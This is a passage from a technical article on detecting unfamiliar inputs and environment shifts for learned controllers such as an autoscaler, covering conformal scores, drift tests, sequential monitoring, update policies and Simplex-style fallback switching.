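The average of σ²_*w*(*x*) is the noise, and the variance of μ_*w*(*x*) is the disagreement between models. Only the disagreement indicates an unfamiliar input. The table gives an invented example for the autoscaler, with five latency models.

| Situation | Predicted averages (ms) | Noise | Disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
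| Familiar bursty traffic | 79, 80, 80, 80, 81 | 12 ms | 0.6 ms | 12.0 ms |
| Unfamiliar steady traffic | 68, 74, 80, 86, 92 | 3 ms | 8.5 ms | 9.0 ms |

A detector that flags any total above 10 ms would intervene during every familiar burst but accept the prediction for the unfamiliar traffic. Collecting more data would not stop the interventions during bursts, because it cannot remove noise. A limit of 5 ms on disagreement alone would classify both cases correctly. The filter must still allow for noise, but during bursts it can widen its margin instead of rejecting the model. It has no reliable margin for the unfamiliar traffic.

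A car may also need to react differently to the two sources. Hodge and colleagues contrast a blurred road sign with one the system has never encountered. A second look may show what the blurred sign is, but it won't help a classifier that has no category for the new one.

### Distance-weighted conformal scores

Gohil and colleagues also tested a detector built on conformal prediction. Their version gives more weight to past errors from similar inputs. For a new input *x*, the weight of old record *i* is

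*w*ᵢ = exp(−distance(*x*, *x*ᵢ) / τ)

where τ sets how quickly a record's influence fades. The margin is the value below which a share 1 − α of the total weight lies. In their test on a learned cluster manager, they used 3,850 old records, τ = 1 and α = 0.1. The system rejected the model's prediction if the uncertainty from the interval was more than 15% of the prediction.

This detector can work only if the interval widens on unfamiliar inputs, and the formula does not ensure that. Suppose the autoscaler has 50 old records at a load of 1 (in thousands of requests per second), each with an error of 12 ms, and 50 at a load of 5, each with an error of 4 ms. With τ = 1, a new input at load 5 gets a 90% margin of 4 ms, because the records at load 5 hold 98% of the weight. A new input at load 15 is 10 away from the load-5 records and 14 away from the load-1 records. All the weights are tiny, but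 the load-5 records still hold 98% of the total, so the margin is again 4 ms, as it would be even at load 1,500.

The margin stays the same because it depends only on the relative sizes of the weights. Moving the input further out multiplies every weight by the same factor, so the factor cancels. With several features the cancellation is only approximate, but far from the data the margin still depends almost entirely on the new input's direction rather than its distance. The margin can never exceed the largest error on the calibration data. In this example, the interval is narrower on the unfamiliar input than on a familiar one at load 1.

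Other work on local weighting gives the new input its own weight. *Localized Conformal Prediction* (Guan, 2021) sets this weight to 1, because the input's distance to itself is zero, and treats the input's unknown error as infinite. At load 15, the 100 old weights add up to 0.002, so the new input holds 99.8% of the total weight and the margin is infinite. In general, the margin is infinite when the old weights add up to less than (1 − α)/α, which is 9 for a 90% margin and 19 for a 95% margin. In the example, this happens above a load of about 6.7. *DANCE* (2026) builds on this idea, and its formula for local weighting also includes the new input in the total. According to that paper, Ghosh and colleagues showed that exponential weights can make conformal predictions more precise.

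With this correction, the method does raise an alarm for inputs far from the old data. But the alarm depends on the sum of the weights, which is in effect a count of similar old records, and not on past errors, so it works like a density detector. It also depends on τ. Hore and Barber (2023), in *Conformal prediction with local weights*, warn that if influence fades too quickly, the margin can be infinite just because too few records count.

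The uncorrected method still reduced missed performance targets in Gohil and colleagues' tests, possibly because the model's errors were already larger at the highest familiar loads. The margin for even higher loads would then come from those records, which would widen the interval. This pattern may not hold in other data, so an operator would have to check for it.

### Why the coverage guarantee does not carry over

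Gohil and colleagues describe conformal prediction as guaranteeing coverage for any data distribution. The standard method does this when old and new data are exchangeable, but distance weights can break the guarantee even on familiar data. Guan proves this with an example that can be adapted to a web service. Suppose 31% of requests are ordinary, and the model predicts their latency perfectly. The other 69% are split equally among 20 unusual kinds, whose latency the model mispredicts. Each unusual kind resembles ordinary requests but not the other unusual kinds.

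Nine out of ten records near any unusual request are ordinary ones with zero error. If the method counts only similar records, its 90% margin there is about zero, which is too small to cover the unusual request. As the number of records grows, coverage approaches 31% instead of the 90% target.

Guan restores the guarantee by replacing the 90% level with one high enough that the method would cover at least 90% of records if each in turn took the place of the new input. This again relies on exchangeability, so it helps only while the new data resemble the old. In tests on crime statistics, *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) found that the coverage of Guan's method deviated notably from the target when the data shifted.

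No choice of weights can close this gap completely, because without further assumptions, a method can guarantee coverage under every covariate shift only if its intervals are too wide to be useful. Hore and Barber add randomness to the weighting and offer approximate guarantees for limited kinds of shift. These guarantees do not cover inputs far outside the old data, because no old errors exist there.

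### Watching inputs or outputs

A detector can examine a model's inputs or its outputs. Distance, density and reconstruction detectors usually examine the inputs. They can raise an alarm even when the model is confident, but they also flag inputs that are new but harmless. For example, if the autoscaler's model takes memory size as an input, a distance detector may flag every reading from a new server with twice the memory, even if memory has no effect on latency. Hodge and colleagues stress that an OOD input is not necessarily unsafe, though a safety argument made for familiar conditions no longer applies to it.

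Rotman and colleagues argue for watching outputs because the system acts on them. If five controllers choose the same compression level on an unfamiliar network, that choice may well be right, and switching away from it would then reduce performance with no benefit. Disagreement among controllers can also reveal poor training on familiar inputs, a problem that an input detector would miss.

However, a filter can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar input. Many classifiers convert a score *s* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−*s*), which gives 95% for a score of 3 and 99.995% for a score of 10. If an unfamiliar prompt produced unusually large activations in a language model, a probe reading those activations could give it a very high or very low score, and so a probability close to 100% or 0%. A detector that relied on low confidence to spot unfamiliar inputs would miss this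 prompt.

To compare the two approaches fairly, Rotman and colleagues set the thresholds so that all three detectors gave equal video quality on the kind of network Pensieve was trained for. Otherwise, a detector could appear better only because its threshold was stricter. They then compared the detectors on other networks, where the choice of signal made a large difference to the results.

Operators can also use both kinds of detector and intervene when either raises an alarm. This catches more problems but also produces more false alarms. If each detector flags 5% of familiar inputs, the pair may flag up to 10%. Both can also fail together when the model lacks the relevant input. The autoscaler's latency model has no input that identifies the server, so neither kind of detector can detect the move to a slower one.

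### What no detector can do

A better algorithm cannot remove all of these blind spots. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) prove in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that a detector trained only on familiar data cannot approach the best possible accuracy for every kind of unfamiliar input, however much of that data it has.

Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of all future inputs will be unfamiliar. The unfamiliar ones will all fall in one of five equal intervals, such as 0.2 to 0.4, but the training data don't show which. Someone who knew the interval could reject everything in it and be wrong only about the familiar inputs there, which are 10% of all inputs. For a detector without that knowledge, rejecting more of the range adds false alarms and removes an equal number of misses, on average across the five cases. Every possible detector therefore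 has an average error rate of 50%, however much familiar data it is trained on.

In this example, familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Fang and colleagues show that detection can be impossible even without overlap, under a condition that limits how complex the detector's decision rule can be. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that the impossibility remains if this limit is removed or if the amount of data needed can vary from case to case. Any finite set of examples has gaps, and the data do not determine whether a gap belongs to the familiar region. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend the impossibility results to AUC, a measure that does not depend on a threshold. Choosing a better threshold therefore cannot solve the problem, which lies in how the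 detector ranks inputs.

These theorems concern success against every possible case, so detection can still work in some cases. Garov and Chaudhuri show that detection is learnable if all unfamiliar inputs lie more than some known distance from the familiar region. In that case, their procedure amounts to nearest-neighbour detection, which accepts an input only if it lies within that distance of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data fill the familiar region. They prove similar results for data whose density changes smoothly.

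The amount of data needed can still be enormous. Dividing each feature's range into ten steps gives 100 cells for two features but ten billion for ten features, and a nearest-neighbour detector needs examples near every cell where familiar inputs occur. Fang and colleagues conclude that "we should not expect a universally working algorithm" and that different situations need different detectors. An operator therefore has to decide which changes are plausible, such as new hardware or heavier traffic, and test the detector on those.

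### Internal features and the state of testing

Many detectors measure distance in a neural network's internal representation, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction, instead of in the raw input. Gohil and colleagues did this for the cluster manager. This can reduce alarms about irrelevant details, because training tends to make the network drop them. But the network can also drop details that become important later. If disk delays hardly varied in the training data, the network may have learned to give them almost no weight. At a site with slow disks, the internal representation and its distance, density and reconstruction error would then all look familiar. Hodge and colleagues describe a related "feature gap", in which an unfamiliar object shares its texture or shape with a familiar one.

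Published tests offer limited help in choosing a detector. Averly and Chao, cited in a review by Hodge and colleagues, compared five scores computed from trained image classifiers. No score was best on every dataset and model, and the best overall was the simplest, the classifier's highest class probability. Another study in the review tested 20 detectors on classifiers trained with unreliable labels and found that the detectors performed clearly worse. This matters for malware filters and guard models, whose labels are often disputed.

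Detectors generally do much better on inputs obviously different from the training data than on inputs that closely resemble it. The review reports over 90% accuracy on these closer cases for CLIP, a model trained on images and text, but the researchers had supplied the names of the unfamiliar classes. Supplying names is useful when operators can list the unfamiliar inputs they expect, but the result doesn't measure performance on inputs nobody anticipated.

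Hodge and colleagues also object to treating detection accuracy as a measure of safety, because a detector that is right 99% of the time may still fail in the cases that cause harm. The standard datasets and software they found are for images, and they call for equivalents in other fields. Engineers choosing a detector for an autoscaler or a malware filter therefore have to build their own test, preferably with data from a machine or site left out of training.

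## How can operators find out that the whole environment has changed?

A detector that judges one input at a time can miss a change that affects every input slightly. It also misses a change in the outcomes that the same inputs produce, as when the autoscaler moved to a slower server and latency rose 40 ms above the prediction. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) distinguishes between asking which observations look unusual and asking whether the stream as a whole has changed. The second question requires evidence from many cases, and operators can collect much of it before they give the filter control.

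### Running the filter without letting it act

A filter in shadow mode records what it would have done but does not act. Uber's team used this mode for its assistants' filter. For the autoscaler, the operators would let every proposed cut go ahead on the new server and compare each prediction with the latency that followed. Because this includes cuts the filter would have blocked, they could measure false alarms as well as misses.

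The drawback of shadow mode is that unsafe cuts go ahead too. Operators can limit the damage by trying it on a small share of the traffic or by keeping spare processors ready. Shadow records also come from an unfiltered system, so operators cannot use them to detect the shift that the filter itself will cause.

A two-sample test can then compare the new records with the old ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between their cumulative curves. If *n* old and *m* new values are independent and come from the same distribution, the gap exceeds about

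1.36 × √((*n* + *m*) / (*nm*))

only 5% of the time. For 99 old and 99 new values, this limit is 0.19. For 10,000 of each, it is 0.019.

What operators compare often matters more than which test they use. The autoscaler filter's score is the predicted latency plus 15 ms, so the same traffic gives the same scores on the slower server. A test on the scores would find no difference, however many records it used. A test on the errors would find a gap close to 1, because nearly every new error is larger than the old ones. Scores alone can reveal a change in the inputs, but operators need outcomes to detect a concept shift.

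If the filter uses many features, operators can train a small classifier to tell recent inputs from old ones, as *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati et al., 2026) does. An AUC near 0.5 on examples held out from training means the classifier has found no difference.

These tests can also raise false alarms, because records from a running service are rarely independent. Latencies measured one second apart are affected by the same queue, so 10,000 readings from Monday and 10,000 from Tuesday may differ by a statistically significant amount on the same server. Operators can allow for this by first comparing ordinary days with each other to learn how large a gap is normal.

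### Holding out whole environments

Shadow mode requires access to the new environment. Before they have that access, designers can only imitate a move by testing on environments they left out of training. The usual test leaves out random rows instead, so every server type appears in both the training and test data. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) cites the WILDS benchmarks as evidence that models can pass such tests and then degrade substantially under real shifts. The models of Google's servers did the same on Amber, a server type absent from their training data.

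Designers hold out whole environments by training and calibrating on all server types but one, testing on the omitted type, and repeating this for each type. The error measured for each environment is closer to what moving to a new environment would produce, but there are usually few environments. In Gohil and colleagues' data, a designer who had trained on Quartz and Topaz and tested only on Jade and Opal would have expected an error of about 12% on the next type, but would have got 56% on Amber.

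### How much evidence is enough

Suppose a filter has no failures in 300 independent trials. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The operators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is roughly 3/*n*. If the filter fails once, the operators need 473 trials in total to make the same claim.

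Thousands of requests to one server do not count as thousands of independent trials of the move. If the filter fails on one server type in five, a test on a single randomly chosen type has an 80% chance of finding nothing wrong, whether it uses 100 requests or a million. When a test covers several servers with *m* requests each, a standard formula for the effective number of trials is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

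where *n* is the total number of requests and ρ is the correlation between failures on the same server. With ten servers, 1,000 requests each and a correlation of only 0.1, the 10,000 requests are worth about 99 independent ones.

The environments themselves therefore have to be the unit of evidence. Suppose the operators have measured the filter's error rate in *k* environments, and the next one is exchangeable with them. Each of the *k* + 1 environments is then equally likely to be the worst, so the chance that the next one is no worse than the worst seen so far is at least

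*k* / (*k* + 1).

For four server types, this chance is 80%. Raising it to 95% takes 19 environments. By the same ranking argument, a 95% conformal margin requires at least 19 past errors.

Even this calculation is optimistic for hardware, because each new generation of servers is usually faster or larger than the earlier ones, so the newest type is more likely than the others to be extreme. The calculation also puts no limit on how much worse the next environment could be. To claim with 95% confidence that a filter fails on fewer than 1% of server types, operators would need to test it on about 300 types without a failure, and no company is likely to have that many.

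### Watching the stream after the move

Operators who keep checking for a change after the move risk a false alarm with every check. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run once a day on fresh data, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) simulates a similar case, in which the operator recomputes an ordinary confidence bound as data arrive. The bound was meant to fail 10% of the time, but its false alarm rate soon rose above that. Making each check stricter solves this problem but slows detection.

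Sequential tests allow for repeated checks from the start. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total

*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ − *s*)

where *e*ₜ is the latest error and *s* is a small allowance for ordinary variation. It raises an alarm when *C*ₜ exceeds a limit *h*. Occasional large errors fade from the total, while a lasting rise accumulates.

Suppose the autoscaler's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 9 ms, which fits the 15 ms margin, and the operators set *s* to 4.5 ms. With a limit of 36 ms, false alarms occur about once in 340 readings, and a lasting rise of 9 ms takes about 8 readings to detect. Raising the limit to 45 ms reduces false alarms to about one in 930 readings but increases the detection time to about 10 readings. The slower server, with its 40 ms rise, would set off the alarm after one or two readings with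 either limit.

Those figures depend on knowing how the errors vary. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) points out that standard statistics such as CUSUM make very strong assumptions about the data's distributions before and after the change, which are usually unknown in practice. A conformal test martingale assumes only exchangeability. For each new error, it computes *p*, the share of all errors so far that are smaller, with ties broken at random. While the data are exchangeable, *p* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

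The test then tracks an imaginary bet against this. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 0.5 + *p* after each reading, so large errors increase the stake and small ones reduce it. As long as nothing has changed, the multiplier averages 1, and the chance that the stake ever reaches *c* is at most 1/*c*. An alarm set to go off when the stake reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely. On the slower server, each reading would multiply the stake by at most 1.5, so this alarm would take at least 12 readings.

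Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, tested such martingales on models that predict wine quality. They trained each model on 1,000 white wines, ran the test on 1,000 more, and then switched to red wines. They split the stake between bets on large values of *p*, bets on small values, and no bet. With a neural network as the model and an alarm set to go off when the martingale reached 100, the alarm came after a median of 55 red wines over 1,000 simulations.

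The delay depended heavily on what the test measured. With a random forest, the delay was 70 wines for signed error but 222 for absolute error, which discards direction. With a support vector model and absolute error, the delay was 720 wines, and at least a quarter of the runs raised no alarm within the 1,000 red wines. The fastest alarm, after 29 wines, came from a score that did not use the wine's quality rating and measured only how far the wine was from the training data. Speed alone is a poor reason to choose a score, because that alarm would come just as quickly if the model predicted red wines perfectly.

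The stake shrinks while the environment stays the same, so if a change comes late, the stake must first recover what it has lost. Vovk and colleagues address this with a version of CUSUM that compares the stake with its lowest earlier value. The guarantee is instead that a false alarm takes at least *c* readings on average. If *c* is 10,000, that minimum average is about a week at one reading per minute, but less than three hours at one per second.

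For a planned move, where the test starts matters more. A martingale that starts on the new server has no change to detect, because the new errors are exchangeable with each other. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, the martingales failed to detect a harmful shift that was present from the start. When the test began with 100 old records, only a small fraction of the runs detected it. Vovk and colleagues used ten times as many old records, which may partly explain their better results. In some of their runs, the evidence stopped growing as errors on red wines became typical of the data. Operators should therefore start the test with a large set of old errors and act on an alarm even if the evidence later weakens.

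### Harmful and harmless shifts

With enough data, a test will detect changes too small to matter. If the autoscaler's average error rises by 0.5 ms, a comparison of 10,000 old and 10,000 new independent readings will show a rise of nearly four standard errors, yet the share of latencies above the margin rises only from 5% to 5.6%. A move to a faster server produces an even clearer shift, but it only makes the filter too cautious.

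Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test whether a chosen error rate has risen by more than a tolerated amount, ε. From the calibration data, they compute an upper bound *U* on the old error rate. As labelled cases arrive from the new environment, they update a lower bound *L*ₜ on the new rate, and raise an alarm when

*L*ₜ > *U* + ε.

The lower bound holds at all times at once, so operators can check it after every case. If the true rise is within the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm stays below a level chosen in advance.

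One experiment tested a network trained on clean handwritten digits on distorted images, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Of the distortions tried, only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although it looks the least serious to a person. Another experiment added fog to photographs at three levels of severity, and only the thickest fog consistently reduced coverage by more than the tolerated 5 points. A test for any change could have raised an alarm in the harmless cases too.

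The amount of old data limits what this method can detect. Suppose the autoscaler exceeded its margin in 5% of 1,000 old cases, and the operators tolerate a rise of 5 points. Hoeffding's bound, the simplest valid upper bound on the old rate, adds 4.3 points at 97.5% confidence, so an alarm requires evidence that the new rate is above 14.3%. When bursts grew to half the traffic, the rate rose to 13%. That exceeds the 10% the operators tolerate, but the test would probably never detect it. With 10,000 old cases, the threshold falls to 11.4% and the test can detect the rise. Podkopaev and Ramdas use considerably tighter bounds that adapt to the variance of the data.

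Operators should also restart the test when the filter moves to a new environment. When conditions may keep changing, the method tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long period of few errors makes a new problem harder to detect. After 9,000 requests with a 5% failure rate, even if every new request failed, it would take 500 of them to raise the average to 10%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) studies a related test for changes that begin at an unknown time. Its expected detection delay is shorter when the error rate rises more.

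All these error-rate tests need labels. The autoscaler gets one within moments, when it measures the latency after a permitted cut, but it never gets one for a cut that the filter blocked. A malware analyst may take weeks to reach a verdict. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, stretch a few true labels by having another model label the remaining cases. In its basic form, their estimate of the error rate is

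rate by model labels on the unlabelled cases + (true rate − rate by model labels) on the labelled cases.

The term in brackets corrects the labelling model's bias, so the estimate is right on average even if that model is poor. A good labelling model makes the estimate less variable.

Zhang and colleagues' method was modestly faster than using true labels alone. They tested it on a language model that answered questions, with one true label and 15 unlabelled cases per step. The error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. Their method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for true labels alone. In a test on images, the error rate passed the limit at step 600, their method raised an alarm at step 760, and true labels alone did so at step 800. A method without any true labels raised no alarm during that test. These delays are long given that the default settings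 allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and stricter settings would lengthen them.

### Choosing a response

Operators also need a plan for responding to an alarm. Hodge and colleagues describe an update strategy, written as part of deployment, that sets out the immediate action, how to assess the alert's impact and how to correct the problem. The immediate action is usually to hand control to a fallback. The correction may be as simple as moving a threshold, or it may require training a new model. If the new server adds a steady 40 ms to every latency, operators can add 40 ms to each prediction. But moving the threshold could not have fixed the malware detector trained in a sandbox, because its ranking of programs had become unreliable.

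Rahman and Tabassum's drift-triggered reliability control makes this distinction automatically for a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. Once a year, it computes a drift score from changes in the model's inputs. It also checks the AUC and the calibration error, which is the gap between predicted probabilities and actual default rates. Recalibration adjusts the probabilities without changing how the model ranks borrowers, whereas retraining can change both.

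| Drift score | Response |
|---|---|
| Low | Do nothing |
| Moderate | Recalibrate if the calibration error is too high, otherwise do nothing |
| High | Retrain, and also recalibrate if the calibration error is too high or the AUC too low |

They tested the rule with data on 1.35 million American loans, using loans from before 2010 for the initial training and loans from 2010 to 2018 for the test. They counted a recalibration as one unit of cost and a retraining as five. Volatility is the average yearly change in AUC plus the average yearly change in calibration error.

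| Policy | Average AUC | Calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Drift-triggered | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

By these figures, the rule achieved about 60% of the AUC gain of yearly retraining for about a quarter of the cost. The exact saving is uncertain because the paper lists only one retraining and two recalibrations for the rule, which would cost 7 units, not 12. The evidence that the rule is more stable is weaker, since the confidence intervals overlap and Rahman and Tabassum chose the drift limits using the same nine years. Low volatility alone is also a doubtful goal. Rahman and Tabassum preferred the steadier version even though a variant with one fewer recalibration had a lower average calibration error,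 0.026. They also assumed that each year's defaults were known by the end of that year, although many loans default later.

The rule has a more serious gap for a filter that moves between machines, because it does nothing when the drift score is low, even if performance has collapsed. The autoscaler's inputs are the same on the slower server, so the drift score would be close to zero and the rule would leave the filter unchanged.

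Other designs learn when to update. In *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, Valli V and Ji (2026) train a policy that decides when to update a model that predicts flight delays. The policy updated the model in 1.6% of periods, compared with 9.9% for a fixed schedule, and raised the F1 score from 0.17 to 0.21. But about 17.5% of the flights were late, so a rule that always predicts a delay would score about 0.30. With a model this weak, the comparison provides little evidence about when to update.

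Lamaakal and colleagues' controller avoids the gap in the drift-triggered rule by checking the error rate whether or not the inputs appear to have changed. It requests labels for a random sample of recent cases and computes an upper bound on their error rate. If the bound is within the limit (20% in the tests), the controller chooses among responses that need few resources, such as recalibration, based on which type of shift seems most likely. Otherwise, it sends cases to a fallback, such as a human reviewer, and schedules either retraining or a return to an earlier model. The table gives results for tissue images from a sequence of hospitals.

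| Policy | Cost | Steps above the error limit | Steps to detect the shift | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise alarms only | 3.2 | 46 | 22 | 210 |
| Adapt the model constantly | 58.0 | 3 | 18 | 74 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 35 | 96 |
| Controller without the error bound | 18.7 | 7 | 19 | 98 |
| Full controller | 24.6 | 0 | 20 | 62 |

The full controller detected the shift barely sooner than the policy that only raised alarms, so its advantage came from the response. On two other image streams, its error rate was above the limit for one step and zero steps, compared with 63 and 52 steps for the alarm-only policy. However, these figures conflict with the paper's own definitions. A recovery time of 62 steps means that the error rate stayed above the limit for 62 steps, which is impossible if the total is zero. The ranking of the policies is plausible, but the exact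 numbers are unreliable.

The error bound also requires many labels. By the paper's formula, the controller needs about 180 at the first step to certify an error rate below 20%, even if every sampled case is correct, and it needs more at later steps. Labels in the tests arrived 50 steps late, so the bound always described cases at least that old. Just after a sudden move, the bound would still describe the old environment, so the first decisions in the new one would need some other protection.

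## What should the controller do when an input is flagged?

An alarm protects the system only if the controller acts on it. The controller usually has to choose an action before anyone knows whether the alarm is correct, and a poor choice can do more damage than the unfamiliar input would have.

### The available responses

The table applies seven responses to the autoscaler and the service it controls.

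| Response | Example | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the input | Record the unusual traffic and carry on | Early warnings and errors that do little harm | Gives no protection |
| Ask a person | Send the proposed cut to an engineer | The decision can wait | People are slow and few |
| Switch to a fallback | Set the number of processors by a fixed rule | A simpler policy can take over at once | Usually costs performance |
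| Widen the margin | Add 30 ms to each prediction instead of 15 ms | The model is still roughly right | Fails if errors exceed the new margin |
| Act both ways | Send a request to two servers and use the first answer | Repeating the action is cheap and harmless | Adds load |
| Retrain | Fit the latency model to new records | The change is lasting and labels are available | Comes too late for the current decision |
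| Shed load | Reject or postpone low-priority requests | Nothing else can protect the service in time | Harms some users |

Operators often need more than one of these responses. Saxena and colleagues note that a fallback limits the harm from a model's poor decisions but doesn't improve the model. Retraining can improve it, but they warn that a malicious program could trigger retraining repeatedly unless the system guards against this.

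There may not be time to ask a person, and the F-16's unconscious pilot could not have answered. A malware analyst can examine a quarantined program the next day, but then the problem is the number of programs to review. The malware detector that could decline to judge unfamiliar traces rejected so many harmless ones on real computers that probably no team could review them all.

A wider margin helps only if it covers the new errors. On the slower server, where latency is 40 ms higher than predicted, a 30 ms margin would block the cut predicted to give 80 ms. It would still permit a cut predicted to give 65 ms, and the real latency would be 105 ms.

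If the controller can take both possible actions, it doesn't need a prediction. Saxena and colleagues use the example of LinnOS, a model that predicts whether a storage drive will respond slowly. In their slides, they suggest replacing LinnOS, when it fails, with a rule based on hedging, which means sending a request to a second drive as a precaution. Hedging every read would double the load on the drives, so it works only if they have spare capacity. Hedging also doesn't suit actions that must not happen twice, such as payments, and it is impossible when the actions conflict, as when an autoscaler must either keep a processor or remove it.

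Shedding load is the most drastic response. Linux sheds load when it runs out of memory and kills a program to free some. Saxena and colleagues would reserve this response for cases where no fallback is feasible.

### Doing nothing is also an action

Rejecting a proposal leaves the current setting in force, so a filter that rejects whatever it doesn't recognise isn't necessarily safe. Suppose a service runs ten copies, each able to handle 100 requests per second. Demand is 800 requests per second and rising by 50 every minute. If unfamiliar traffic makes the filter reject every proposal, including proposals to add copies, the service will run out of capacity in four minutes. The same thing happens if the autoscaler crashes or waits for an engineer who is asleep.

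The filter could reject cuts and let increases through, since an unnecessary increase usually costs only money. A robot arm holding a heavy object or a car on a motorway may have no obviously safe direction. Designers therefore have to choose the default action as carefully as any other, and work out how long the system can safely go without a new decision.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

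The Simplex architecture is a standard control engineering design for switching to a trusted fallback while the fallback can still keep the system safe. It hands over control entirely instead of adjusting the task policy's actions. It is one form of run time assurance, which is Hobbs and colleagues' term for safety filtering. The safety proof depends only on the monitor, the switching rule and the fallback, so engineers can change the task policy without repeating the proof.

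The switching rule has to act while the fallback can still succeed. Let the autoscaler's fallback be a fixed rule that orders extra copies as soon as it takes over. If copies take one minute to start and demand never grows by more than 50 requests per second each minute, the fallback has to take over before demand passes 950. A monitor that waited until demand reached 1,000 would switch just as the service became overloaded. The rule is therefore to switch when

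demand + (fastest growth × start-up time) ≥ capacity.

For more complicated systems, engineers can either work out the recoverable region in advance or have a monitor simulate the fallback at every step. The monitor predicts the state that the proposed action would produce and simulates the fallback from there. If the simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a state known to be safe, such as a vehicle at rest, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback takes over, and it can still succeed because the previous action passed the same test.

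Simulation makes it easier to move a filter to a new environment, since engineers only have to update the simulator's parameters instead of recomputing the whole region. But predictions become less accurate over longer simulations, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the safety guarantee is invalid if the real system deviates significantly from its model.

Switching early leaves room for such errors but causes more interruptions. In a 1995 study of how late the F-16's filter should switch, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers concluded that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off.

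Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied the design to a neural network that balances a pendulum on a rotating arm. The fallback is a standard linear controller. The monitor computes an instability index, *x*ᵀ*Px*, where *x* contains the angles and speeds and the matrix *P* comes from an analysis of the fallback. The fallback should be able to recover from any state with an index below 1, so the monitor switches to it when the index reaches 1. After a hard push, the network drove the pendulum towards instability, and the fallback took over and steadied it. This is one illustrative episode, and they give no success rate for the pendulum.

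Their monitor also treats a missing command as a fault. Every 2 ms it checks whether the network has delivered a new one. In 10,000 samples, the slowest command took 3.98 ms to arrive, just within the 4 ms control period. On a slightly slower computer, some commands would miss that deadline even if the network's decisions were just as good.

### Planning for a later alarm

A switching rule is useful only if the system can still recover when the alarm comes. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) therefore change how the system behaves before any alarm. Their example is a delivery drone that detects obstacles with a camera and a neural network. If the network becomes unreliable, the drone should land, but landing immediately might put it on a busy road.

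Fallback-Safe MPC builds on model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again. Each time, it makes one plan that pursues the task using the camera and a fallback plan that uses only measurements that remain reliable without the camera, such as speed. The fallback plan must end in a recovery set, a group of states where the system can stay safe without the camera, such as standing on the ground away from the road. It must also work for every disturbance and every normal camera error within chosen bounds.

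The controller's plan for the task and its fallback plan must begin with the same action. If an alarm comes one step later, the drone has already taken the first step of a workable fallback plan and only has to continue it. If the best action for the task leaves no workable fallback plan, the controller has to choose a different action.

In a simulation, the drone slowed down before the road and crossed only once it had a fallback plan that ended on the far side. Another controller, which started looking for a landing place only after the camera failed, landed on the road. An autoscaler could apply the same idea by cutting capacity only if it could restore it in time if its latency model proved unreliable a minute later.

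The drone simulations assumed a perfect alarm, so Sinha and colleagues tested a real one on a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway, with braking to a stop as the fallback. They had trained the aircraft's neural network on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings. In an initial demonstration without the fallback, rain began after 20 seconds and all 20 aircraft ran off the runway.

The alarm used the reconstruction error of an autoencoder as its score. The researchers set its threshold using 100 trial runs in varied weather, rather than familiar data as most designers do. They recorded the score at the first serious perception error in each run that had one. With 99 such errors and a tolerated miss rate of 5%, the alarm sounds when a score exceeds the fifth-lowest recorded score. This method controls misses but requires examples of failure.

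In 900 further runs, the miss rate stayed within the predicted bound at every setting. When the researchers set the bound on failures at 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the aircraft that the fallback stopped would otherwise have failed, so up to a fifth of the stops were unnecessary. The probability of a safe run is at least

1 − δ − 1/(*m* + 1) − *D*

where δ is the tolerated miss rate, *m* is the number of recorded errors, and *D* is the total variation distance between conditions at the first error in the trial runs and in use. If the weather and the controller stay the same, *D* is zero. After a move to a different airport, *D* is unknown and the bound may guarantee nothing until the operators carry out new trial runs there. They would need far fewer runs than the images needed to retrain the network.

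### Guardrails in an operating system

Most of this planning is impractical for an operating system, which makes too many decisions and is too hard to model. Saxena and colleagues instead propose guardrails, which check specified properties while the system runs and take a preset action when one of them does not hold.

| What the guardrail checks | Property | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | They resemble the training data | The range and quartiles of each feature still match |
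| Outputs | Small changes in input cause only small changes in output | A network controller does not overreact to noisy measurements |
| Outputs | They are within legal bounds | A scheduler never chooses a processor group that does not exist |
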